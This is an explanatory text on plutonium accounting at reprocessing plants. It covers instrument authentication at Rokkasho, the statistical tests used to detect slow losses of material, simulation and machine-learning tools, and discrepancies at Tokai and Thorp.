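Rokkasho was expensive to protect because it had more than 50 measuring systems and about 70 cameras. Johnson and Ehinger report that most of the shared systems originally had little or no authentication. Adding it later raised their total cost significantly. Inspectors gave up the plan to share one system, which measures plutonium in waste drums, because they could not justify the cost of authentication. They now choose drums at random and measure them again with their own gamma-ray detector, which takes about 15 minutes per drum.

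The IAEA also began its information system much too late. JNFL had to change the format of its declarations and how it sent them, and both changes were costly.

The LASCAR experts preferred independent equipment in principle, and accepted shared instruments only if inspectors authenticated them. In 2009, Tolk and Zendel called sharing "the only viable solution" for increasingly automated plants. They argued that it saves money and reduces the radiation dose to inspectors and technicians. The IAEA's agreements with states also require the agency to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

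A month later, Ehinger and Johnson gave the opposite advice. After the experience at Rokkasho, they "highly recommended" that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have their own instruments wherever possible. They thought this might even have been cheaper, because the IAEA would have spent less on authentication. But they gave no cost comparison, and in 2010 they wrote that the IAEA could not afford all the equipment for a large commercial plant by itself.

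Tolk and Merkle warn in *The impact of safeguards authentication measures on the facility operator* that authenticating shared equipment severely limits the operator's access to it and can disrupt the plant. The operator may have to wait for the IAEA before repairing a sealed instrument that fails, and needs the IAEA's approval to install a software update.

Both sides agree that the IAEA should take part in the design from the start, because authentication is much harder to add later. Rokkasho's mix of independent and shared tank gauges seems sensible. Buying precision gauges for the 80 vessels with shared gauges would probably add less assurance than protecting the gauges well on the 12 vessels with independent ones.

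### Would the system work without a cooperative operator?

Lyman objects that Rokkasho's safeguards depend on goodwill. He quotes members of the team that developed them, who named "the open and full cooperation between all parties" as the most important factor in their success. He thinks even the most advanced system would probably fail if the operator or the state were hostile, which is when safeguards matter most. He also criticizes the IAEA for sharing its laboratory with the operator, because this could make tampering easier.

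The IAEA shares the laboratory with NMCC, not with JNFL as Lyman claims. But this only partly answers his criticism, because NMCC works for the Japanese government, and the IAEA's task is to check that this government keeps its promise. Ehinger and Johnson therefore want protection against a state that uses its knowledge of shared equipment to help the operator.

Tolk and Zendel say that partners often ask, "Why don't you trust us?", and answer that the IAEA must regard a partner as a potential adversary unless the agency's Director General orders otherwise. Seals, signed data and the declare-first rule are meant to work even if the operator is dishonest. Tolk and Zendel write that without such protections, inspectors asked whether anyone has ever tampered with the IAEA's data or equipment could only answer "I don't know".

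This reply works better for a finished system than for one under construction. JNFL cut metal sheaths out of its input tank at the IAEA's request, built scale models to improve its estimates and shared the cost of the equipment. A hostile operator could have refused or delayed all of this, and signing the data would not have helped. Even at a finished plant, inspectors need the operator's electricity, lighting and sampling system, as the 2023 blackout showed. An operator who withdrew them would attract attention at once, but inspectors would still have to find out whether any plutonium was missing.

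## Which statistical tests turn a series of balances into an alarm?

A plant that closes its balance every ten days produces about 36 balances a year, and inspectors have to test them as a series to find a slow loss. But measurement errors carry over from one balance to the next, and some of them produce the same pattern as a loss.

### Why one balance affects the next

Consecutive balances share an inventory, so an error in measuring it shifts their MUFs in opposite directions. A systematic error in measuring the flow shifts every MUF in the same direction until someone recalibrates the instrument.

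Statisticians measure such links with the covariance. It is positive if two quantities tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. Suppose the error in one inventory has a variance of v, and the random and systematic errors in one period's flows have variances of r and s. If the plant runs steadily and nobody recalibrates anything, three successive balances have these covariances:

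| | MUF₁ | MUF₂ | MUF₃ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **MUF₁** | 2v + r + s | s − v | s |
| **MUF₂** | s − v | 2v + r + s | s − v |
| **MUF₃** | s | s − v | 2v + r + s |

Each diagonal entry is the variance of one balance, σMUF squared. It contains 2v because every balance uses two inventories. Neighboring balances share one inventory, which contributes −v to their covariance, and all three balances share the systematic error.

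Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, worked out the numbers for a model plant that separates 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its balance every five working days. Its inventory of about 450 kg gives v = 4.5, and its flows give r = 0.5 and s = 6.6, all in square kilograms:

| | MUF₁ | MUF₂ | MUF₃ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **MUF₁** | 16.0 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
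| **MUF₂** | 2.1 | 16.0 | 2.1 |
| **MUF₃** | 6.6 | 2.1 | 16.0 |

σMUF is 4 kg for one balance. For the sum of 60 balances, the standard deviation is 154 kg, because the systematic error keeps adding up. If the balances were independent, it would be 4 × √60, or 31 kg. Recalibrating after every inventory would reduce the 154 kg to about 21 kg.

### From single balances to Page's test

The simplest test compares each balance with its own alarm level:

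MUFₜ > c × σMUF

The constant c sets the false-alarm rate. This test works best if the whole loss happens in one period. If someone took 4 kg a week from the model plant and c were 3, each balance would have only about a 2% chance of setting off an alarm.

Inspectors can instead add up all the balances so far, which gives the cumulative MUF:

CUMUFₜ = MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUFₜ

CUMUF is the running sum of the balances. The inventories in between cancel out, so it equals one long balance from the first opening inventory to the latest closing one. It suits a steady loss that begins at the start of the series. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *CuMUF*, it performs worse if the loss comes late in the series. By then the sum already contains the errors of all the earlier periods.

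A third approach is to remove the links between the balances first. For each new balance, the analyst uses the covariances to predict MUF from the earlier values, subtracts the prediction, and divides the remainder by its standard deviation:

SITMUFₜ = (MUFₜ − predicted MUFₜ) / σ of the remainder

The name stands for standardized independent MUF. If nothing is missing and the covariances are right, the new values are independent of each other, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For the model plant, the first three are:

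SITMUF₁ = MUF₁ / 4.00

SITMUF₂ = (MUF₂ − 0.13 MUF₁) / 3.97

SITMUF₃ = (MUF₃ − 0.40 MUF₁ − 0.08 MUF₂) / 3.63

The second balance gets less weight than the first in predicting the third, because the inventory error it shares with the third partly offsets the systematic error.

If the first three MUFs are all 4 kg, the SITMUF values are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6. They shrink because a badly calibrated tank would also produce equal MUFs, so each further 4 kg is less surprising than the last. SITMUF is therefore good at detecting a change in the series but poor at detecting a loss that was there from the beginning.

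Inspectors usually apply Page's test to the SITMUF values. The statistician E. S. Page published it in the 1950s, and it became a common tool of industrial quality control. It keeps a running sum S, which starts at zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest SITMUF value and k is a fixed allowance. A value above k raises the sum, a value below k lowers it, and the sum can never fall below zero. If S passes a threshold h, there is an alarm. Here is an example with k = 0.5 and an illustrative threshold of 3:

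| Balance | x | Calculation | S |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.3 + 1.8 − 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.6 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 3.3 |

The fifth balance sets off the alarm, although no single value was above 2.

The floor at zero matters if the loss starts late. Suppose ten earlier balances added up to −4. A plain sum of all 15 values would be only 1.6, well within its standard deviation of 3.9 (√15). Page's sum would probably have been near zero when the loss began, so the five high values would still raise it to about 3.3.

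Page's test is best for a loss that starts at an unknown time, continues at a constant rate and then stops. The ideal k is half the loss per period, measured in standard deviations, so k = 0.5 suits a loss of one standard deviation per period. Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* suggests that inspectors might run the test twice on the same series, with a small k for protracted losses and a large k for abrupt ones.

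### Holding false alarms to 5% a year

If inspectors accept a 5% false-alarm rate for each of 36 independent balances in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or 84%. The usual convention is therefore a 5% rate for the whole year, which requires a higher alarm level for each balance.

This changes the earlier figures for a plant handling 7,500 kg of plutonium a year, with a 1% flow error and a 2 kg error in each inventory. The last two columns give the chance of an alarm if 8 kg disappears within one period, treating the balances as independent:

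| Balance period | Alarm level for 5% a year | Chance at 5% per balance | Chance at 5% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One year | 1.6σ | 6% | 6% |
| One month | 2.6σ | 32% | 7% |
| Ten days | 3.0σ | 74% | 24% |
| One week | 3.1σ | 81% | 28% |

Shorter periods still help, but much less than the per-balance figures suggest. A loss would have to be about 16 kg, instead of 12 kg, to have a 95% chance of detection in a ten-day balance.

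Statisticians set the threshold for Page's test to give a chosen average time between false alarms. Burr and colleagues treat one false alarm in 20 years as equivalent to a 5% chance of a false alarm each year. At that rate, with k = 0.5, a standard approximation gives a threshold of about 3.7 for monthly balances, 4.7 for ten-day balances and 5.1 for weekly ones. The threshold of 3 in the example would produce a false alarm about every 118 balances, or roughly every three years at a plant that closes its balance every ten days.

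Analysts can also find thresholds by simulation. *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* (Beedgen, 1987) describes a program for this, written at the Karlsruhe nuclear research center. The program uses the plant's own measurement errors to generate many series of balances in which no material is missing, then sets thresholds that only 5% of the series exceed.

Those thresholds depend on accurate estimates of measurement error. Beedgen simulated a plant with 1% errors in its input measurements and tested the balances with thresholds meant for 0.3% errors. Both CUMUF and Page's test far exceeded their thresholds, though no plutonium was missing. When he set the assumed error to 1%, the alarms disappeared. An operator could use such alarms to check its error estimates, but only if it already knew that nothing was missing.

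SITMUF depends on the error figures for both σMUF and the covariances. Burr and Hamada (2014) compared it with methods that smooth or model the series of MUFs without using the covariances. SITMUF did better when the covariances were right. It also tolerated modest errors in them across a large number of idealized plants, but not necessarily at every plant, which is a weakness for inspectors because they have to deal with one particular plant.

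Running several tests at once also raises the false-alarm rate, unless the 5% allowed for false alarms is divided among them. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore advise against using every available test and suggest combining two.

### Why no test is best for every loss

If inspectors knew how much a thief would take in each period, they could use the Neyman–Pearson test. No other test has a higher chance of detection at the same false-alarm rate. It uses a weighted sum of the MUFs, with weights that depend on the pattern of the loss. Inspectors don't know the pattern, so they can't use this test, but they can compare other tests with it.

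The workshop that Gupta reported on compared eight tests under one set of conditions, because earlier studies had used different assumptions. Avenhaus and colleagues continued this work with six tests and 60 balances of five working days each. They set the false-alarm rate at 5% for the whole series and assumed that nobody had recalibrated the instruments or falsified the data. These are some of their detection probabilities for a loss of 50 kg:

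| How the 50 kg disappears | CUMUF, tested every period | Single transformed balances | Cumulative test on transformed balances | Best possible test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Evenly over periods 11–50 | 6.6% | 24.5% | 95.7% | 99.9% |
| In two blocks of six periods | 6.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| In eight separate periods | 6.4% | 62.0% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
| Evenly over all 60 periods | 8.5% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.3% |

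(The transformed balances are MUFs with the predicted part removed, as in SITMUF. The cumulative test resembles Page's but looks for gains as well as losses.)

The cumulative test almost always detects someone taking 1.25 kg in each of 40 periods (first row), but no test has even a 10% chance of detecting someone who takes the same total at 0.83 kg in each of 60 periods (last row).

A graph of CUMUF over time shows why. A constant flow error makes CUMUF climb or fall in a straight line. A loss that runs through all 60 periods does the same, so nobody can tell the two apart. But a loss that starts in period 11 and stops in period 50 bends the line. CUMUF would be about 8 kg below the straight line at period 10 and 8 kg above it at period 50, while each inventory has a standard error of only about 2 kg.

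This success depends on the flow error staying the same for all 60 periods. If staff recalibrated the input tank halfway through, the line might bend even if no material had been lost. Inspectors would then have to allow for a new, unknown error, and a loss that began that day would be much harder to recognize.

When the loss came in two blocks, the tests on transformed balances raised an alarm an average of about two to four periods after the first removal. By then roughly 11–23 kg was missing, so even a 99.9% detection probability would not guarantee that inspectors noticed the loss before a state had one significant quantity.

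A thief could also plan the loss to be as hard as possible to detect. Avenhaus and Jaech showed in 1981 that the best way to do this is to take amounts proportional to the row sums of the covariance matrix. For the three balances above, the sums are 24.8, 20.3 and 24.8, so someone who wanted 8 kg would take about 2.8, 2.3 and 2.8 kg. The best defense against this plan is to add up all the MUFs and test the total once, at the end. This test has the best guaranteed chance of detection, but it is also the slowest.

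CUMUF has its own blind spot if inspectors test it in every period. In another of Beedgen's examples, 30 kg disappeared from a smaller model plant in the last of 23 periods, and CUMUF had only about an 11% chance of revealing it. Beedgen tried a newer test called GEMUF, which estimates the unknown pattern of the loss from the MUFs themselves:

GEMUF = MUFᵀ Σ⁻¹ MUF

Here MUF is the list of all the balances, and Σ is their covariance matrix. For independent balances, the formula divides each squared MUF by its variance and adds the results. GEMUF clearly exceeded its threshold in Beedgen's example. One drawback is that squaring removes the sign, so an apparent gain of 30 kg would set off the same alarm as a loss of 30 kg.

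### A loss that crosses the end of the year

Testing for missing material only at the yearly clean-out is convenient, but Burr and colleagues show that a thief could lower the chance of detection by splitting a theft across two accounting years. A loss of 3.3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly balance, has a 95% chance of detection if it falls within one accounting year. If the thief takes the same amount evenly from July to the following June, each accounting year contains only half the loss, or 1.65σ. Each yearly test has a 50% chance of missing it, so the chance that at least one gives an alarm is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%.

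They simulated the same losses with Page's test on monthly balances, with k = 0.5 and a false alarm about every 20 years:

| Loss | Yearly test | Page's test on monthly balances |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3.3σ, all in one month | 95% | 99% |
| 3.3σ, spread over 12 months in two accounting years | 75% | 79% |
| 1.65σ, all in one month | 50% | 96% |

Page's test is much better for the smaller abrupt loss because one month's balance has a smaller error than a whole year's. Its advantage is slight for the loss that crosses the end of the year.

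Burr and colleagues also combined Page's test with a yearly test and split the 5% between them. The combination detected the loss across two years 88% of the time. It is unclear whether this is an improvement, because the paper gives both 79% and 89% for Page's test alone. A moving 12-month total reached 95%, but it was designed for a loss lasting exactly 12 months, and inspectors would not know the duration in advance.

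These percentages are less reassuring when converted to kilograms. The same paper assumes a yearly σ of 24 kg for a large plant, so 1.65σ is about 40 kg, or five significant quantities. The calculation also treats the monthly values as independent. A flow error that lasted all year would violate this assumption, and using the SITMUF method to remove the error would also remove part of a steady loss from the data.

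### How slowly could someone take 8 kg?

If someone takes 8 kg in equal amounts over 36 ten-day periods, the loss is 0.22 kg per period. With a σMUF of about 3.5 kg, that raises each balance by only 0.06 standard deviations. Page's test with k = 0.5 subtracts about eight times that amount every period, so the loss has almost no effect on the sum. A smaller k would help, but random errors would also build up in the sum, so the threshold would have to be higher.

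The inspectors' best option is to add up the whole year. The result depends on whether the flow error changes from one period to the next:

| Error in the measured flow | σ for the whole year | Chance of an alarm if 8 kg is missing |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1%, the same all year | 75 kg | 6% |
| 1%, independent in each period | 13 kg | 15% |
| 0.3%, the same all year | 23 kg | 10% |
| 0.3%, independent in each period | 4.7 kg | 52% |

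In the first row, the 1% error still adds up to 75 kg, as it did with one balance a year, even though the year is now divided into 36 parts. The last row shows what excellent measurements could achieve, but the operator would need a fresh, independent calibration every ten days, which is hardly realistic at Rokkasho, where recalibration is slow. A modern plant is probably closest to the third row, where accounting would miss this loss about nine times out of ten.

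Burr and colleagues cite earlier work showing that closing the balance more often can make a plant less likely to detect a loss spread over a long time. Inspectors with 36 balances can still add them up to get the yearly one, but every interim test uses up part of the 5% allowance for false alarms, so the final test needs a higher alarm level.

Closing the balance often can lower the chance of detecting a loss, and the size of the drop depends on the test. In the study by Avenhaus and colleagues, a single test at the end had a 94.5% chance of detecting a steady loss of 500 kg over all 60 periods. Testing CUMUF in every period lowered this only slightly, to 90.3%, and allowed earlier warning. The cumulative test on transformed balances, which did well against other losses, had only a 26.4% chance. Inspectors who close the balance often should therefore test CUMUF as well as using Page's test.

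### Adding data from individual tanks

Hybrid tests combine the balances with process-monitoring data, which can show a small loss in one tank that would be hidden by the measurement errors of the whole plant. Burr and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated plant that separates spent fuel with an electric current instead of acid. They followed 13 vessels: one at the input, eight inside the plant and four at the outputs. For each vessel, they calculated the daily difference between the measured and predicted amounts. These differences and the plant's MUF gave them 14 series.

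The standard deviation was 0.70 units for the daily MUF and 0.04 for the input vessel's own series. A loss of 0.2 units at the input would therefore be five standard deviations in the vessel's series but less than a third of one in the MUF.

The hybrid test applies Page's test to each of the 14 series. At the end of every balance period, it compares either the highest of the 14 results or their average with a threshold. A second test handles all the series together and carries the sums into the next period, so that a thief cannot escape detection by spreading the loss across the boundary between periods. In the simulations, the highest result worked better for a loss from the input vessel, and the average worked better for a loss spread over all 13 vessels.

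Each extra series is also another opportunity for a false alarm, so the thresholds have to rise. If a thief takes a little from many tanks over many periods, inspectors may do better with the MUF alone. Burr and colleagues summarize this trade-off as "no free lunch". Tank data mainly help inspectors detect abrupt losses or plutonium leaving through a waste stream, and find the cause of an alarm.

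Software that compares flow rates at fixed times can produce false differences of 1–2% just because a flow changed between two readings. It is more reliable to compare whole transfers, as inspectors do at Rokkasho, or to check that a tank's contents stay constant when nothing is flowing. A loss from a resting tank is easiest to notice because the gauge's systematic error cancels.

Analysts can calculate a hybrid test's chance of detection only for a particular route out of the plant. Lyman had objected that nobody can foresee every route, and Burr and colleagues agree. They would tune the test to the routes that experts consider most likely, and claim only that the chance of an alarm for any other credible route would exceed the false-alarm rate. This is a weak guarantee, because if the false-alarm rate were 5%, a 6% chance of an alarm would satisfy it.

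Cipiti's *Advanced Reprocessing Plant Monitoring Systems* reports more encouraging results from a Sandia simulation that balanced the total mass or volume in each part of the plant every four hours. Page's test gave an alarm before half of an 8 kg loss was complete, even when the removal took 1,600 hours, or about 67 days. The simulation assumed that some bulk measurements were accurate to about 0.1%. When the thief replaced the solution with another liquid, the bulk balance did not reveal the loss, but a separate plutonium balance did.

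That plutonium balance needed measurements accurate to 0.2% in the tanks with the most plutonium, although 10% was enough elsewhere. The best in-line plutonium instrument that Cipiti cites was accurate to 1.7%. He also tested how well a balance could cover the spent fuel at the start of the process. With 5% errors, the test could detect the removal of 8 kg only if it took about 8 hours or less. The limit rose to about 320 hours with 1% errors and about 640 hours, or just under four weeks, with 0.5% errors.

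### Simulation software and machine learning

Japan's NMCC built its own simulator for a large plant that makes mixed-oxide fuel. In *Features of statistical tests adopted in the Near Real Time Accountancy system*, Nakahara, Kikuchi and colleagues explain that holdup still affects a balance drawn up without a clean-out. They remove the resulting unknown bias from each MUF and apply single, cumulative and Page's tests to the corrected series, which they expect to be relatively sensitive to a loss. This correction has the same weakness as SITMUF, since a loss as steady as the bias would be hard to distinguish from the bias.

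Sandia National Laboratories in the United States publishes a free program, MAPIT, that calculates MUF, CUMUF, SITMUF and Page's test from real or simulated data. Sandia notes that SITMUF's thresholds depend only on the number of balances, so analysts do not need a new simulation for every plant. MAPIT's graphical version fixes k at 0.5, so users who want to look for much slower losses have to change k through the programming interface.

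Shoman, Honnold and colleagues (2025), in *MPACT Safeguards Modeling*, report that MAPIT can now also simulate recalibration. Previously, it kept each instrument's systematic error constant for the whole run. Users can choose how often each instrument gets a new systematic error, to test how much a plant would gain from frequent recalibration.

The 2025 version also includes two forms of GEMUF. One uses each MUF as the estimate of that period's loss. The other estimates the loss by averaging five consecutive balances, with triple weight on the middle one. Averaging reduces random scatter, but it spreads an abrupt loss over several periods, and the full average is available only two periods later.

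Other researchers have tried machine learning, partly to make use of cheap, imprecise instruments that contribute little to a conventional balance. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues (2021), in *Applied Machine Learning for Simulated Reprocessing Safeguards*, trained neural networks on a simulated plant running normally. The networks learned to predict the readings in several areas of the plant, and a second algorithm flagged unusual prediction errors. An alarm required more than one unusual result; the rule could require, for example, ten among the last 15.

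The team compared this method with Page's test on SITMUF and found that it could do better, but only after they had solved several practical problems. Noise is one of the main difficulties. *Enhancing Nuclear Safeguards with Time Series Sketching-Based Nuclear Material Loss Tracking*, a 2025 conference paper by Huang, Evans and colleagues from GE Vernova and Sandia, reports that earlier methods of this type were too sensitive to measurement error. Their own system compresses the stream of readings into a short summary that leaves out much of the noise, then uses the summary to predict the next readings. Large prediction errors point to a possible loss. An AI model that can interpret the plant's flow diagram then sorts the affected instruments from upstream to downstream, and the first one marks the probable location of the loss.

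Huang and colleagues report that the system detected kinds of losses that were not in its training data and identified where they began. If it could do the same in a real plant, inspectors would know which tank to sample first, which they cannot learn from a plant-wide MUF. But both teams used simulated data, so they could be certain that no theft occurred during the training period. If a loss were already under way during training at a working plant, the network would learn to treat it as normal.

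## How has plutonium accounting performed at working plants?

Several working plants have had plutonium discrepancies of many significant quantities that took months or years to explain. Staff and inspectors had to find out whether any plutonium was missing, which analysts know from the start in a simulation. The best-documented cases come from two plants at Tokai in Japan and from Thorp, a large reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England.

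### Plutonium dust in the gloveboxes

Tokai's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility began making mixed-oxide fuel in 1988. Its operator, PNC, soon noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the equipment. PNC and Los Alamos designed a detector system to measure this holdup in place, but its measurements had an overall uncertainty of about 15%, according to Lyman. By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium, more than eight significant quantities.

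The plutonium was probably still in the gloveboxes, but the detectors were not accurate enough to confirm it. An error of 15% in 69 kg is about 10 kg, so the detectors could easily have given the same reading if the gloveboxes had held only 61 kg and someone had taken the other 8 kg. The IAEA therefore wanted PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, remove the powder and analyze it chemically.

PNC resisted, and the dispute became public only in 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, the Washington group that had published Miller's paper, disclosed the discrepancy. On 10 May, Japanese officials confirmed that the plutonium had collected as dust inside 17 gloveboxes, according to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), a report in the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor. A PNC spokesman said, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line."

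PNC then agreed to shut the plant, recover the powder and install new gloveboxes and better detectors. In November 1996, more than two years after the disclosure and after spending $100 million, it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. That limit was still slightly above one significant quantity.

According to Richet's summary, near-real-time accountancy began at this plant in 1999, so inspectors probably had no formal test for a series of balances while the gap was growing. Such a test might have revealed the gap earlier, but it could not have identified the cause. A gap of 69 kg over about six years averages roughly 1 kg a month, and theft at that rate would have produced the same series of balances.

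Tokai had a similar problem with scrap from decades of fuel research. Press reports in the mid-1990s estimated that the scrap contained 100–150 kg of plutonium. Detectors worked well on clean scrap, but moisture and other impurities gave off extra neutrons, and for heavily contaminated scrap the error was 10–50%, compared with the IAEA's standard of 4%. Even a 10% error would make σ for 150 kg of plutonium 15 kg and the detection threshold about 49 kg. In 1998 the IAEA reported that the operator would spend five years making the scrap uniform enough for chemical analysis. Lyman, writing in 2005, could find no public account of how this had gone.

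### The 206 kg difference at the reprocessing plant

On 28 January 2003, Japan's science ministry announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since opening in 1977. The shortfall was about 3% of the roughly 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted in total. The ministry denied that anyone could have removed plutonium illicitly, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003).

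This was a shipper-receiver difference, added up over 25 years. MUF compares measured amounts, but here one side was the reactor operators' computer estimate. Suppose a reactor operator calculates that a shipment contains 100 kg, and the plant measures 97 kg in its input tank. The shipper-receiver difference is 3 kg, but the process area's books start with 97 kg. If the plant then recovers all 97 kg, its MUF is zero. The other 3 kg might have gone missing before the tank, or might never have existed.

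On 1 April the ministry published a revised figure of 59 kg. It explained the revision in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report to Japan's Atomic Energy Commission:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---:|
| Washed off filters into liquid waste, bypassing the input tank | 106 kg |
| Lost to radioactive decay before the input measurement | 29 kg |
| Left on the cladding hulls | 12 kg |
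| Remaining difference | 59 kg |

The largest item came from the step that removes solids from the dissolved fuel. When staff washed the filters, some undissolved material went straight to the waste tanks. Better laboratory methods later showed that these tanks held 94 kg of plutonium, and another 17 kg had already gone to the plant that turns liquid waste into glass. About 4 kg of the total had passed through the input tank first, so the ministry left that 4 kg out of the correction.

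The operator measured the hulls with a neutron counter it had developed with Los Alamos. One plutonium isotope decays into americium fairly quickly, so fuel stored in a pond for years contains less plutonium when it is measured than when it left the reactor. The operator began correcting its accounts for this decay in 1994.

More than half of the 206 kg discrepancy at Tokai was real plutonium that had left by routes nobody had measured properly. The ministry attributed the discrepancy to a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), but that description is too simple.

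The ministry considered the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium processed, reasonable given the errors in the measurements and the reactor codes. The IAEA confirmed the revised figures. Lyman doubted that anyone could know the corrections so precisely. His doubt is fair, because an error of 7%, the IAEA's target for measuring plutonium in dilute waste, would be about 7 kg on the largest item alone, so the remaining difference could be several kilograms higher or lower than 59 kg. But IAEA inspectors had arranged to sample the waste themselves, so the explanation for that item does not depend only on the operator's word.

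The IAEA and the Japanese authorities had also known about the problem for years. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003) reports that they agreed in 1996 on random sampling of the waste tanks. In 1998 the IAEA told the Japanese authorities that its measurements differed from the operator's declarations. The plant stood idle from 1997 to 2000, and the two sides used the time to improve the operator's methods. In 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the agency still believed that nobody had diverted any of the plant's plutonium. The ministry conceded that the correction had taken too long.

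The monthly balances the plant had kept since 1990 or 1991 could not have revealed this gap, even if the operator had closed them more often. They covered only the process area, which starts at the input tank, and the plutonium from the filters had never reached that tank.

Ehinger and Johnson report that the IAEA later studied Tokai's past differences and found a separate bias for each type of reactor. The agency now compares the fuel manufacturer's data with the reprocessing plant's measurements, leaving out the reactor operator's estimate, which can't be verified. They also advise inspectors to watch for filter changes and washing, since a disturbance at the start of the process can add to the difference.

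### The leak at Thorp

Thorp opened in 1994 and could reprocess up to 5 tonnes of fuel a day. According to Foulkes of British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), in *Production and Verification of Materials Measurement Data for Near Real Time Accountancy*, the company adopted near-real-time accountancy there for its own purposes, because so much plutonium would be in process. Foulkes expected the method would also give inspectors short-term assurance against diversion. Jones, also of BNFL, calls the method "vastly superior" to conventional accounting in *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL*, partly because it would detect abrupt losses sooner. In 2001, staff from BNFL and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, described the system at Thorp as "fully operational".

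The plant first measured its plutonium accurately in two accountancy tanks. Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006), in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield*, explain that gauges alone were not accurate enough, so the designers hung the tanks from load cells and staff weighed them whole. The original design included blocks to stop the tanks from moving sideways, but a later change left them out. Because the tanks hung without these blocks, they swayed every time staff mixed the contents, and after 11 years the feed pipe of one tank cracked from fatigue and leaked.

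The leak may have begun in July 2004, and the pipe probably gave way on 15 January 2005. On 20 April, a camera showed about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel on the floor of the sealed cell. Lyman says it contained 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. Livens and Bodel give 22 tonnes and 160 kg in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a case study that draws on the British safety regulator's 2007 investigation. By either figure, at least 20 significant quantities of plutonium had leaked. The cell's steel lining held all the liquid, and the operator recovered it within months.

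The operating company's board of inquiry reconstructed the warnings. Nuclear Engineering International gives the dates from the board's report:

| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| August 2004 | The shipper-receiver difference for one batch of work is 0.59%, outside the normal ±0.45% |
| 28 August 2004 | Liquid from the sump, the low point of the cell floor, contains 50 grams of uranium per litre |
| 15 January 2005 | The sump level rises 8 cm and the cell warms by 3 °C |
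| 17 March 2005 | The difference for the second batch of work is 3% |
| 13–14 April 2005 | Final differences for the first and third batches are 3.9% and 9% |
| 18 April 2005 | A mass balance shows about 19 tonnes of uranium missing |

The August sample should have revealed the leak. Thorp's designers expected the sumps to stay clean, and the board wrote that only a significant leak could explain so much uranium. But a computer link was down, so the laboratory faxed the result, and nobody entered it into the system until after the leak was discovered. The sump's level gauge was stuck, and operators had grown used to ignoring it because it had produced more than 100 low-level alarms in eight months.

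The remaining check was the accounts. Thorp's staff calculated the shipper-receiver difference for each campaign (a batch of fuel from one customer), but the result could come more than a month after the campaign ended. The second campaign ran from 9 September to 29 January, and its 3% difference appeared 47 days later. By then, some of the liquid had been on the floor for about seven months.

An independent check confirmed the 3% figure, but staff still thought it was a mistake in a complicated calculation. Early figures for the third campaign showed no significant loss, which seemed to support them. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) attributes the delay to a belief at every level that a modern plant with welded pipes could not lose so much material. An earlier leak, found in 1998, had also gone unnoticed for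 years. The camera inspection came 34 days after the first clear accounting result, longer than the IAEA's one-month goal even without counting the months before that result.

The solution escaped from the pipe leading into the accountancy tank, before anyone had measured it, which is probably why near-real-time accountancy missed the leak. Monthly balances missed the filter waste at Tokai for the same reason. Balances that started from the tank's reading would have looked normal. Only a comparison with the reactor operators' estimates could show the loss, and Thorp made that comparison once per campaign.

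Lyman was harsher, calling the 2001 claim "a bluff" because BNFL's review of the leak stated that the accounting system was not designed to track material in anything close to real time. That statement was about the accounting system in general, so it is hard to reconcile with "fully operational" for any part of the plant, although the leak's position allows the more charitable explanation that the system could have worked downstream of the tank. Lyman also found no sign that Euratom had raised the alarm, although its inspectors had access to the operator's accounts and to process data of their own.

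The campaign accounts would have been poor at detecting a smaller loss. With a normal range of ±0.45%, a loss of 8 kg could pass as ordinary variation in any campaign with more than about 1,800 kg of plutonium. Roughly 180 tonnes of fuel contain that much plutonium, and Thorp could process that amount of fuel in five weeks at full speed.

The operator pleaded guilty to breaching its site license and paid a fine of £500,000. Thorp received permission to restart in January 2007. The preferred repair was to bypass the broken tank and account for the material by volume instead of weight, in buffer tanks further along. REF's *Keeping Track of Nuclear Fuel in Reprocessing*, a case study of university research, reports that statisticians had worked on the volume method since the 1990s and developed it further with BNFL from 2005. Thorp stopped reprocessing in 2018.

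### Do these cases show that safeguards fail?

Miller argued in 1990 that the IAEA's detection goals were a reasonable test of safeguards and that large plants could not meet them. The 246 kg threshold was his estimate for Rokkasho. Lyman used the later cases to show that the problem was practical as well as statistical. Inspectors and operators could take years to resolve a known discrepancy, and the IAEA was reluctant to treat an unresolved one as a violation.

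In 2002 Euratom found an unacceptable amount of plutonium unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Cadarache, France. The operator blamed differences between its measurements and the inspectors', as well as poor records of old material. Euratom accepted this explanation about two years later.

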